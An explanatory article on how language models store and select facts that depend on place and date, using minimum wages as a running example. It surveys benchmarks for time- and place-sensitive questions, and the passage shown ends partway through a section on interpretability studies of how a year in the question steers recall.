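# How language models handle facts that depend on place and date

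## What makes a fact depend on place and date

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions from what they learned in training. Some facts are true everywhere and permanently, but many others, such as tax rates, office-holders and the wording of a statute, are true only in one country, state or city, or only for some months or years. To answer a question about one of these, a model needs a correct value and the place and date it applies to.

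The legal minimum hourly wage depends on both place and date. The table gives it for Britain and California on two dates. The British figures come from the UK government's page *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates*, and the Californian figures from the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California’s minimum wage set to increase to $16.90 per hour* (2025).

| | 1 June 2025 | 1 June 2026 |
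|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, aged 21 or over | £12.21 | £12.71 |
| California | $16.50 | $16.90 |

The two rows change on different days. California's rate changes on 1 January and the British rate on 1 April, so in February 2026 a Californian worker was already on the new rate while a British worker was still on the old one. The British minimum also depends on age. Workers aged 18 to 20 have a lower minimum (£10.85 from April 2026), and the age at which the top rate begins fell from 25 to 23 in April 2021 and to 21 in April 2024. Some Californian cities and counties set a higher minimum than the state does.

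### Conditional facts and fixed facts

A conditional fact is a fact whose correct value changes with a condition, here a date or a place. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, write such a fact as a function with three inputs:

*f*(*a*, *s*, *r*) = *o*

Here *s* is the subject, *r* is the relation (the property the question asks about), *o* is the object (the value), and *a* is the anchor (the words in the question that state the condition). In the paper's example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single correct ending without a date. The correct club is Real Madrid if the anchor is "in 2010" and Juventus if it is "in 2020". A fact is conditional when at least two anchors give different values for the same subject and relation, that is, when *f*(*a*, *s*, *r*) ≠ *f*(*a*′, *s*, *r*) for some pair *a* and *a*′.

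Niwa and colleagues use only years as anchors, but places fit the same scheme. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), a collection of questions whose answers vary with context, gives each question either a temporal or a geographical context, such as "2017" or "Tokyo". For simplicity, it does not combine the two. The wage example needs both. Its anchor is the pair (United Kingdom, 1 June 2026), its subject is a worker aged 21 or over, its relation is the minimum hourly wage, and its value is £12.71. The United Kingdom could equally be the subject, with only the date in the anchor, but keeping the place there too is more useful here because people often leave it out of the question.

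Each value has a valid time, the period during which it is true in the world. For £12.71, that period runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027. An anchor identifies a single value only if it falls within one valid time, which can depend on the place. "In 2026" is precise enough for California, where one state rate covers the calendar year, but not for the United Kingdom, where two rates apply that year.

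A fixed fact does not depend on the anchor. "The capital of France is" has the same ending whatever year the question names, so the subject and relation are enough to determine the answer. Most research on how models recall facts has used examples of this kind. Strictly, though, few facts are fixed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats factual knowledge as stable but acknowledges that even world capitals can change, and Zhang and Choi mention Kazakhstan, which moved its capital from Almaty to the city now called Astana in 1997. In practice, a fixed fact is one whose value stays the same under every anchor that people are likely to use.

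### How one model comes to hold several values

A language model is trained to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. After each error, training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The weights don't store wages in a table with a column for the date. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without documents or search, and a closed-book test measures only that knowledge.

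The training text comes from many years and countries, so it contains many different minimum wages. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *History of California Minimum Wage* lists thirty dates between 1916 and 2018 when a new rate took effect, starting at 16 cents an hour and ending at $11.00 for larger employers. A California news story from 2018 could call $11.00 "the minimum wage" because its readers knew the year and the state. The training text includes that sentence alongside British pages, pages about the US federal minimum and pages from 2026, and often nothing in the sentence itself shows which place or year it refers to.

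Research on contradictory training text usually addresses a different problem. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers documents that give contradictory answers to the same question, but in mathematics, where one of the answers is an error. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) defines a conflict as two biographies of one person that differ in a single attribute. Two pages on California's minimum wage, one from 2018 and one from 2026, would look like this kind of conflict, but both are correct. A model has to keep both values and connect each to its year, because if it kept only the better-supported value, it could not answer questions about the other year.

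*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how a model's recall of a fact varies with how often the fact appeared in training. By that measure, a model would recall a newly announced rate much less well than one that has had a year of news stories, pay guides and job advertisements. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that models give outdated answers because the older fact appeared more often in training. A stale fact is a stored fact that was once correct but has since been superseded.

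A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has little or no training text. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the reliable cutoff as "the date through which the model’s knowledge is most extensive and reliable". It gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, which was released that September, and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model sold at the same time. Two Anthropic customers could therefore get answers from models whose reliable cutoffs were sixteen months apart. Researchers who measure a model's cutoff also don't always find the date its developer states.

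A model's cutoff limits the values it can learn by when they were published, not by when they apply. Germany's minimum wage and California's both rise on 1 January 2027. An ordinance of November 2025 set the German rate at €14.60 (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Fünfte Verordnung zur Anpassung der Höhe des Mindestlohns*, 2025). The Californian rate, $17.40, became official only when the state's Department of Finance certified it on 31 July 2026 (California Department of Industrial Relations, *California’s minimum wage set to increase to $17.40 per hour*, 2026). A model with a cutoff of June 2026 may well have learned the German rate for 2027 but could only estimate the Californian one.

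Retrieval software gets around the cutoff by fetching documents, from the web or a private collection, and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. The model then has newer values, but it must still work out which one applies. The British government's page, for example, lists nine successive top rates, from £8.21 to £13.21, and puts the rates for both April 2026 and April 2027 under the heading "Current rates". Legislation databases record law by version and territory because of the same difficulty.

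### Three causes of error

Suppose a worker in Sacramento asks in December 2026 what California's minimum wage is, and a model answers $16.50, which was correct until the end of 2025. The model may be missing the fact because its training ended before anyone published the 2026 rate. It may have learned both rates and selected the wrong one. Or it may have applied the wrong condition, assuming that the year was 2025 and giving the correct rate for that year. A test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot distinguish these errors, because all three produce the same answer.

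The simplest case is a missing fact. A closed-book model with a June 2026 cutoff cannot recall the answer to "What will the minimum wage in California be on 1 January 2027?" because the figure, $17.40, is not in its weights, and rewording the question will not help. The British rate for April 2027, £13.21, is missing for the same reason. *It's good to be flexible* (Cominetti, 2026), written for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, dates the Chancellor's announcement of that rate to 28 October 2026, after the cutoff. The remedy is to supply the value through retrieval or further training.

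A model can sometimes infer a value that was missing from its training data. CalChamber's *Minimum wage*, a guide for Californian employers, explains that the state rate follows inflation, rises by at most 3.5 percent a year and is rounded to the nearest ten cents. If the rate starts at $16.90, only six or seven rates are possible for 2027. A model that had learned the rule might pick $17.40 and pass a test of a fact it was never trained on.

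In wrong selection, a model has learned the correct value but gives another. Suppose a model that has learned both £12.21 and £12.71 is asked "What was the UK minimum wage for a 30-year-old in May 2026?" and answers £12.21. The question contains all the details needed to select £12.71, and more training on wage tables would add nothing that the weights lack. Hossain and colleagues call missing knowledge a gap and wrong selection a preference, and argue that the standard remedies (retrieval, editing the weights, continued training) all treat the error as a gap. Correcting a preference requires changing which stored value the model gives, and a more explicit date in the prompt can be enough. Rewording also helps diagnose the error. If a clearer place or date brings out £12.71, and the prompt has not given the number away, the model had very probably already learned it.

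A model is most likely to assume the wrong place or date when the question is short. Someone in Manchester types "What is the minimum wage?" and the model replies $7.25, which is the US federal rate. This is a default answer, the one a model gives when the question states no date or place. The model has stored the correct rate for the United States but answers for the wrong country. Better wage data would not fix this error, because the model needs to know where the person is, or to ask.

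Software companies already give models some of this information. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude receives the current date at the start of every conversation on the company's website and mobile apps, but not through the interface that other developers use to connect their own programs. The date alone does not supply facts the model lacks, and the instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also state the model's cutoff and tell it to warn users that later changes may have made its answer out of date. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation lets developers pass a country, region, city and time zone to the search tool. These features can also introduce errors. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, davidg707 reported that the web tool told models the user was in the United States when the developer had given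 no location.

The difference between wrong selection and wrong condition is not always clear. When a model answers a present-tense question with last year's wage, it may have used the wrong year, or it may have used no particular year and produced the more familiar number. The answer is the same in both cases, which is one reason researchers examine what happens inside the model between question and answer.

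### Looking inside a language model

The output of a language model at each step is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These token probabilities let researchers compare two candidate answers even when the model would print neither. An answer of several tokens gets the product of their probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so Hossain and colleagues take the average of the logarithms instead:

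score = (1/*n*) × [log *P*(token 1) + … + log *P*(token *n*)]

Each probability in the sum is conditional on the question and the answer's earlier tokens. Some methods use only an answer's first token, so they cannot distinguish £12.21 from £12.71 if both begin with the same token. Niwa and colleagues leave out pairs of answers that share a first token.

Between input and output, the text passes through a stack of layers, each performing the same kind of calculation with its own weights. The models that Hossain and colleagues examine have 28 or 32 layers. Researchers ask whether a date begins to affect the answer in the early, middle or upper layers.

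Each layer contains multiple attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and moves information from those tokens in that proportion. In "In 2026, the minimum wage in California is", a head at the final "is" could draw on "2026", "California" or neither. The other main part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately.

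The residual stream is a long list of numbers that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads the list and adds its results to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In studies, the model's "state" at some layer and token usually means this list at that point.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal states, which are lists of numbers. It multiplies each number by a separate weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict something, such as whether the model is about to give an outdated answer. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the state, but not that the model uses it.

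Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal state. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "in 2025" and "in 2026". They copy the state at one layer and one token from the first run into the second, then let the second run finish. If the answer switches from the 2026 wage to the 2025 wage, the copied state carried the effect of the year in a form that later layers use. If the answer does not change, the year may still affect it through other positions or layers.

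## Measuring accuracy by date and place: SituatedQA and later tests

Researchers measure how often a model answers correctly with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Most keys have one answer per question, but a conditional fact needs a separate answer for each date or place, which makes the key harder to write and keep correct.

### SituatedQA, 2021

Zhang and Choi built SituatedQA from triples of a question, a context and an answer. A question is context-dependent if its answer changes with the time or place. When the context is a time, the answer is the one that was correct for someone asking then. For example, the answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" is Reggie Miller for 2005 and Ray Allen for 2014. When the context is a place, the answer is the one that is correct there, so the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959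 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria.

The questions came from four existing English collections, including Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Crowdworkers judged whether each answer depended on time or place, and a question counted as dependent if at least two of them agreed. For the time-dependent questions, workers looked up the current answer and the previous one, with the start and end dates of each. Place-dependent questions were scarce because the annotators of the older collections had often rejected them as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi therefore took questions that named a place, deleted the place, and had workers supply answers for up to two other places.

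About 16.5 percent of the questions in NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, have answers that depend on date or place. The share in SituatedQA is higher, at roughly 30 to 40 percent. Zhang and Choi deliberately included more questions of a kind that often depends on time, and they created place-dependent questions by deleting place names from existing ones, so that figure isn't an estimate for ordinary questions. Many of the time-dependent answers changed after only about a year.

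SituatedQA then tested two systems of the period: DPR, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and extracts an answer from them, and BART-large, a closed-book model, which answers without retrieving any text. Each system answered the questions alone, then with a phrase such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo" added, and then with the phrase again after further training on such examples. The scores are the percentage of answers that matched the key exactly, apart from minor differences in formatting.

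| | Question alone | Date or place added | Added, after further training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, retrieval | 19.4 | 18.6 | 23.0 | 57.0 |
| Time, closed-book | 16.2 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 57.0 |
| Place, retrieval | 6.1 | 25.0 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
| Place, closed-book | 7.1 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 34.0 |

These scores are dated, because both systems are tiny by today's standards. Even the human scores are low, partly because exact matching rejects "5 July 1945" when the key has "July 5, 1945". It is more interesting that naming the place quadrupled the retrieval system's score, while naming the date did not help either system until they had further training. Adding a date to questions whose answer did not depend on time cut the retrieval system's score from 44.2 to 28.8.

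Zhang and Choi also counted how often an answer was correct for *any* of the contexts in the answer key. When the question named a place, this raised the closed-book model's score from 14.5 to 22.6 percent, so about 8 answers in 100 were right for a different place. When the question named no place, the retrieval system was right 23.8 percent of the time if the expected answer was for the United States, 10.0 percent if it was for India and 2.9 percent if it was for a rarely mentioned place. The first two figures come from only 42 and 20 questions.

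When Zhang and Choi replaced the retrieval system's December 2018 version of Wikipedia with the February 2021 version, accuracy on questions whose answers had changed since 2018 rose only from 7.2 to 11.5 percent. On questions whose answers had stayed the same, accuracy was about 27 percent with either version.

### Recalling the past, with misleading text in the prompt

Most later tests focused on time. TempLAMA used fill-in-the-blank statements whose answers depend on the year. FreshQA received regular updates to its questions to keep its answer key current. DyKnow, from 2024, tested whether models could recall facts that change.

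*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also tests for a problem that retrieval creates, which is that the text in the prompt can be accurate but come from the wrong period. It uses dated facts about countries, companies, athletes and organizations from Wikidata, a public database, updated to the end of 2024. GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models tested.

The questions that tested only recall covered either a single day ("Who served as the CEO of Apple on 1 January 1998?") or a whole term of office. GPT-4o answered 72.0 percent of the single-day questions and 75.8 percent of the whole-term questions correctly. Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.3 and 73.6 percent, and Llama 2 7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 39.6 and 24.4 percent. Scores varied more by topic than by wording, averaging about 80 percent for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for organizations. The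 same models would therefore score much higher on a benchmark made up mostly of questions about presidents.

In a typical question with mismatched text, the model had to say who was US president on 11 July 2007, while the prompt included a paragraph about Donald Trump's election victory of November 2024. GPT-4o answered 57.3 percent of such questions correctly, Llama 3.1 70B 61.2 percent, Qwen2.5 72B 26.6 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues compared five models on the same questions with and without the paragraph. Text from after the date in the question lowered scores by 47.7 percent on average, and old text with a question about the present lowered them by 18.2 percent. When the paragraph contained no dates, the share of GPT-4o's answers that repeated the paragraph's value rose from 14.6 to 39.6 percent.

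EvolveBench's headline score for GPT-4o, 79.36, is a poor guide to the abilities described above because it averages those results with much easier tasks, such as putting two events in order (95.1) and declining to answer questions about 2050 (99.4). Qwen2.5 7B declined 98 percent of the questions about 2050 but recalled only a third of the single-day facts. The average also leaves out the task on which GPT-4o did worst of the ten, with a score of 44.7. In that task, a model must count forward a number of days and name whoever held the post on the resulting date. Including it lowers GPT-4o's average to 75.9.

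### Questions about the present

A present-tense question can be unfair when models have different cutoffs, because the newer model's training data may include an answer published after the older model was trained. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives its benchmark, evolveQA, a separate answer key for each cutoff, so that models lose no marks for facts that appeared after their stated cutoff. The key for Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, is based only on documents dated no later than that.

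They also avoided famous people and countries, which models memorize easily. Their 922 questions come from dated announcements: 550 from updates to Amazon's cloud service AWS, 203 from updates to Microsoft's Azure, and 169 from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question is how far back a function in Amazon's call-center software can fetch data (the answer is 90 days).

The twelve models, six open and six closed, scored between 6 and 31 percent lower on these questions than on questions whose answers had not changed. Accuracy was 53 to 76 percent on multiple choice but 12 to 51 percent when the model had to produce the answer itself. In 32 to 45 percent of cases, a model gave an outdated answer to the open question and then picked the current one from a list, even though the wrong options included superseded values where possible. Nakshatri and colleagues take this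 as evidence that the models' weights already contained the newer value. Some of those picks will have been lucky guesses, so the share of cases in which the model had the newer value is probably lower. Still, a benchmark that used only multiple choice would have missed most of the problem.

The questions in evolveQA have no dates, and only the newest value counts as correct, so a model could score perfectly without knowing when the older values applied.

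### Marking the dates as well as the answer

A model can name the right person but get the dates wrong. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the King of Sweden but gets the start date of his reign wrong. The model would get full marks on an ordinary benchmark, but if it relies on that date, it will answer incorrectly when someone asks about a day close to the change of monarch.

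Their benchmark, TDBench, generates questions from temporal databases, tables in which each row has a start date and an end date. The method has three steps. It first selects columns for which a rule called a temporal functional dependency is true:

*X* →ᵀ *Y*

This means that the values in *X* determine the value in *Y* at every moment. For example, a country and a role determine a name, because a country has only one president at a time. Each question therefore has a single answer at any given moment. The program then adds a time condition using one of the thirteen possible relations between two periods, such as "before", "during" or "overlap". GPT-4o turns the database query into English, which it did correctly 91.5 percent of the time, and the database supplies the answer. One of the resulting questions is about the president of Brazil whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May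 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, and a model must also give 1 January 2019 as the end of the term.

Kim and colleagues produced 7,881 questions this way, from Wikipedia data and from tables on subjects such as carbon taxes and same-sex marriage laws. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. On questions about current facts, accuracy fell by an average of 21.7 percentage points when the dates had to be right too. Another language model graded the dates. Human checkers agreed with its grades 91.1 percent of the time, so grading errors may account for a small part of the drop.

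Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, are stricter about dates and also tested newer models. Their benchmark, TIDE, has 3,050 questions on 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. For a free-text answer whose key contains *n* dates, of which the model gets *m* right, the score is:

*S* = ½ × (*m*/*n*) + ½ × [*m* = *n* and the content is correct]

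The bracket equals 1 if both conditions are true and 0 otherwise. When the key has one date, an answer with the wrong date scores zero whatever else it contains, and an answer with the right date but the wrong content scores one half. The accuracy figures below count only answers with full marks.

Without documents, the nine models correctly stated the rule in force on a given date in 29 to 46 percent of cases, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest. When the question gave the date indirectly, as in "three years later", no model exceeded 12.4 percent. Sobhani and colleagues point out that a low closed-book score may only mean that the customs documents were missing from the training data. That doesn't explain the errors models made when given the right documents, where the best scores were 75.3 percent for stated dates (GPT-5.2) and 68.0 percent for indirect ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5). When the prompt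 also contained a confident statement of the wrong version, no model exceeded 27.6 percent. At least for customs rules, then, models of late 2025 and 2026 still had the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found in GPT-4o's generation. TIDE's published results do not cover models released since, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Country and year together

*TiEBe* (2025) varies time and place together. SituatedQA treats them separately, and the tests of dated facts above do not systematically vary both. *TiEBe* draws on Wikipedia's yearly summaries of notable events for 22 countries and the world as a whole, from 2015 to April 2025. The countries are the three most populous in each world region, plus Portugal, which shares a language with Brazil. The summaries yielded about 21,000 events, of which 17,370 had a source the researchers could still retrieve.

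Each event belongs to a country and a year, so a grid of scores by country and year can show where a model knows less. A low score for one country in one year suggests that the model lacks facts. It is little evidence that the model selects the wrong value, because the outcome of a 2019 election does not change in 2020 and there is no other value to choose. To test selection across the grid, a benchmark would need the same relation in every cell, such as the minimum wage in each country in each year.

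### When the answer key is out of date

SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, includes the question "What is the most populated country in the world?" Its key has China. India has since overtaken China, so a model that answers correctly loses the mark and a model with stale knowledge gains it. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common this is in five popular benchmarks. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers, and calculated three figures:

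- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of these questions for which the key differs from the current answer.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share for which the model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy against the current answers minus its accuracy against the key.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 such questions and its answer key is outdated on 30. A model that gives the current answer to every question scores 70, while a model that gives the answers that were correct when the key was written scores 100. The up-to-date model has a misleading rate of 30 percent and a gap of +30 points.

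On 19 July 2025, the drift score was 24 percent for Natural Questions, 28 percent for SelfAware, 37 percent for both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64 percent for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. These percentages count only each benchmark's time-sensitive questions. They are probably somewhat too high, because a manual check found that about one in ten retrieved answers did not match the evidence behind them, and a wrong "current" answer can make a correct answer key look outdated.

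The misleading rate ranged from 8 to 24 percent across eight models, mostly small ones released in 2023 and 2024. It was generally highest for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to their being newer. That explanation is weak, since Llama 3.2 3B came out after GPT-4o mini and had much lower rates. GPT-4o mini's rate of 24.06 percent on Natural Questions is also odd. An answer key can mislead only where it is outdated, which it was for 24.19 percent of questions, so the model would have to have given the current answer to nearly all of them. GPT-4o mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, and Qwen2.5 14B helped decide when to search further, which may partly explain their agreement with those answers.

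BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the passages also become outdated. Without the passages, Qwen2.5 7B matched the current answers 2.7 points more often than it matched the dataset's answer key. When given the passages, it matched the key 12.2 points more often than the current answers, because the outdated passages led it to old answers that the key still marks as correct.

An answer key goes out of date much more slowly if each answer includes the time for which it is valid. Ray Allen remains the right answer "as of 2014" even after later players break the record, while the undated question needs a new answer each time the record is broken. The test must also give the model the date, or it will still credit the wrong answers.

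### Chatbots on facts that had just changed

Benchmarks usually test a model on its own, but the products people use may add web search, so their errors can differ. Search Engine World, a trade site for search marketers, ran its own test of fifteen such assistants in early July 2026 and reported it in *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*. The tester asked each assistant the same 50 questions in German and in English, with its default settings. Forty-four questions concerned facts that had recently changed, such as office-holders, laws and prices, many of them German. The other six were controls about facts that had not changed.

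Of the 1,500 answers, 242 (16 percent) were outdated or wrong. None of the errors was on a control question, so the error rate on the 1,320 answers about changed facts was 18 percent. Out of 100 answers from each product, Claude had no errors, Meta AI and DeepSeek had 3 each, ChatGPT had 8, Gemini 16, Mistral 30 and Microsoft's Copilot 52. Mistral gave the price of the Deutschlandticket, a monthly public transport pass, as €49 "in 2026", but it had risen to €58 in 2025 and €63 in 2026. ChatGPT gave the current VAT rate on restaurant meals in Germany when asked in German and an outdated one when asked in English.

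Searching the web may well help assistants stay current, but it doesn't explain the ranking. The tester says the assistants that stayed current were those that searched on every question, yet Copilot visibly searched and still came last. Meta AI was among the best on changed facts, although it displayed no sources in Search Engine World's *Which AI systems actually read the live web*, a separate test with health questions. The tester also concludes that assistants miss changes but never invent them, which is a lot to infer from six control facts. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, is better designed to test this because its controls are the administrative units that the reform left unchanged.

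Journalists have found the same kind of error. The German broadcaster DW put questions to four assistants as part of a larger study, and one answer named Olaf Scholz as Chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union's report on that study, found major accuracy problems in a fifth of more than 3,000 answers. That category includes both outdated and invented information, so the figure doesn't show how often answers were outdated.

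### What a good test must fix

A question containing "current" or "latest" has no definite answer unless the date of asking is specified. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) specifies it in the prompt, which tells the model to interpret "current", "today", "last year" and similar words relative to a stated year. For a value that changes mid-year, such as the British minimum wage, the prompt would have to give at least the month as well.

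The date a question is asked can differ from the period it asks about. Someone in December 2026 can ask about the British wage in April 2026 or in April 2027. SituatedQA's phrase "as of 2017" sets only the date of asking, so the period has to come from the wording of the question. This works for "Who holds the record?" but is awkward for "Who held it before that?"

Questions also need to state the place explicitly, because their language is a poor substitute. In its health test, Search Engine World asked sixteen assistants in English which number a person in Germany should call in an emergency. Most gave 911, the American number, instead of 112. When the questions were in German, all sixteen gave the right number. A benchmark that translates its questions without naming a country can therefore accidentally change the place a model assumes, and the score will then reflect that wrong assumption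 instead of missing knowledge.

Finally, the answer key should list every acceptable form of the answer and the values that used to be correct, so that a marker can separate stale answers from other errors. ViAdminShift stores old answers for this reason. If the key lists €49 as an earlier price of the Deutschlandticket, a marker can record Mistral's answer of €49 as stale. Perplexity gave the German basic tax allowance as €12,816, which was neither the 2025 figure (€12,096) nor the 2026 one (€12,348), so a marker using the same kind of key would record that answer as wrong but not stale.

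## How a year in the question selects the answer inside the model

A model that has learned Cristiano Ronaldo's career completes "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with "Real Madrid." If the year is 2020, it completes the sentence with "Juventus." In a 2026 paper, Niwa and colleagues traced how the year changes the answer inside four models with publicly available weights. They found that the year changes the model's internal state for Ronaldo, making that year's club a more likely answer. The year also acts directly at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

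### How a model recalls a fixed fact

The work builds on an earlier account of how models recall facts that have a single value. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed that account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion weights). They used about 1,200 unfinished sentences per model. For example, the model had to complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

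The researchers mainly used attention knockout, which stops one position in the text from drawing information from another across a band of neighboring layers. They then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A large fall means the answer depended on information passing between those two positions in those layers.

The account has three stages:

1. In the early layers, the model adds many facts about the subject to the state at the subject's last token. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens that this state favored most came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Most of the enrichment came from the MLPs, and switching off the early ones in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88 percent.
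2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position. Blocking it cut the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent.
3. In somewhat later layers, attention heads at the final position extract the one attribute that the relation calls for. Blocking the final position from the subject cut the probability by up to 60 percent.

The details vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token.

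This account works for "The capital of France is", but it is incomplete for Ronaldo. The enriched state would contain several clubs, and "played for" would select clubs rather than birthplaces or trophies, but nothing in the three stages then chooses between Real Madrid and Juventus. The year has to affect the computation somewhere, and it could do so in at least three places: at the subject, at the words of the relation, or at the final position.

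### Questions that differ only in the year

The questions came from TempLAMA, which Dhingra, Cole and colleagues introduced in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). The dataset has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements built from Wikidata, each tied to a year from 2010 to 2020. They cover nine relations, including a player's team, a politician's office, a person's employer and a company's owner.

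Niwa and colleagues rewrote the TempLAMA test set in one fixed form, "In [year], [subject] [relation]", and placed five completed examples before each question to show the model the format. The examples never shared a year, subject or relation with the question. They studied the four models that scored highest on TempLAMA among the open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters they tried: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

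Most of the experiments compare two questions that are identical except for the year and have different answers. They use a pair only if the model answers both questions correctly. The model must therefore have stored both answers, and any difference inside it comes from the year.

Most of the measurements use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token before it converts them to probabilities. In the Ronaldo example, the measure is the logit for Real Madrid minus the logit for Juventus, using the first token of each club's name. This difference should be high when the year is 2010 and low when the year is 2020.

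### Where the year enters

The researchers first used attention knockout to find which parts of the question draw on the year. They blocked attention to "2010" from the subject ("Cristiano Ronaldo"), the relation ("played") or the final token ("for"), in bands of nine layers.

Blocking the subject from the year in the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. Blocking the final token from the year did little in the earliest layers but lowered the probability from the middle of the network onward. Blocking the relation from the year had a small effect. The order was the same in all four models, although the effect sizes and exact layers varied.

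Niwa and colleagues distinguish a subject-mediated route, in which the year first changes the subject's state, from a direct route, in which the final position takes in the year itself. They suggest that the relation hardly needs the year because the subject and year together already narrow down what the question could be about.

### What the year changes in the subject

If the year alters the model's state for Ronaldo, copying that state into another question should transfer the answer too. The researchers tested this with activation patching, copying the state at the last token of "Ronaldo" from the 2010 question into the 2020 question, one layer at a time.

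The logit for the 2010 answer rose and the logit for the 2020 answer fell. When a subject had other answers for other years, the logits for those answers hardly changed, whereas a state that merely contained more information about the subject would have raised them all. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

There is a simpler explanation to exclude, which is that the year adds the same "2010" signal to every subject and later layers do the rest. In that case the state **h** of any subject *i* in year *t* would be its state in another year *t*′ plus a shared vector **τ**:

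**h**ᵢ(*t*) ≈ **h**ᵢ(*t*′) + **τ**(*t*, *t*′)

The researchers estimated **τ** for 2010 and 2020 by subtracting the 2020 state from the 2010 state for many other subjects and averaging the differences. They then added this average to Ronaldo's 2020 state and compared the sum with the real 2010 state. In both runs they blocked all attention to the year in the question, so the model could not get the year from anywhere else.

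At the layer where the two differed most, the real state recovered 24 to 38 percent of the logit difference between the two questions. The shared signal recovered at most 10 percent, and nothing in the DeepSeek model. It therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the effect, and most of what the year changes is specific to the subject. However, the test covers only a signal that adds the same vector to every subject, so it would miss a general year signal that combined with the subject in a more complicated way.

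### From the subject's state to the answer

The final position still has to extract a club from the subject's state, and this step depends much more on the relation than on the year. Niwa and colleagues changed either the relation (from "played for" to "was attending") or the year, and recorded how attention from the final position to the subject was distributed across the heads. Changing the relation shifted that distribution more than changing the year, at every layer of every model. The year thus mainly changes what the subject's state contains, while the relation changes which heads read from it.

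To check that these heads affect the answer, the researchers picked the 10 percent whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, and removed only what those heads carried from the subject to the final position. They selected the heads on one part of the data and tested them on another, to avoid choosing heads that happened to suit the test questions.

| Heads removed | Correct first token lost its top rank |
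|---|---|
| Sensitive to the relation | 52 to 67% of questions |
| Chosen at random, with contributions of similar size | 8 to 12% |
| Sensitive to the year | 2 to 5% |

The comparison with the random heads is more informative, because the year-sensitive heads matched the removed heads only in number per layer and may have carried less information.

### The direct route and the upper MLPs

On the direct route, attention brings the year to the final position, but that alone does not favor either club. The researchers isolated what the final position had drawn from "2010", subtracted what it had drawn from "2020", and added the difference to the 2020 run at every layer. They measured the effect with a recovery score:

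*R* = (*D* after the change − *D* for 2020) / (*D* for 2010 − *D* for 2020)

*D* is the logit for Real Madrid minus the logit for Juventus. A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the 2010 preference.

The average recovery score was between 0.37 and 0.49, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated the change while fixing every MLP output at the final position to its value in the 2020 run, and the recovery score fell to 0.01 or less. The MLPs are therefore necessary for turning the year into a preference for a club.

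Measuring how much each MLP's output pushed the answer toward one club or the other showed where this step happens. The year barely changed that push in the lower and middle layers. The push began to favor the correct club only in a band of upper layers, so the preference appears late instead of building up gradually.

### How the two routes combine

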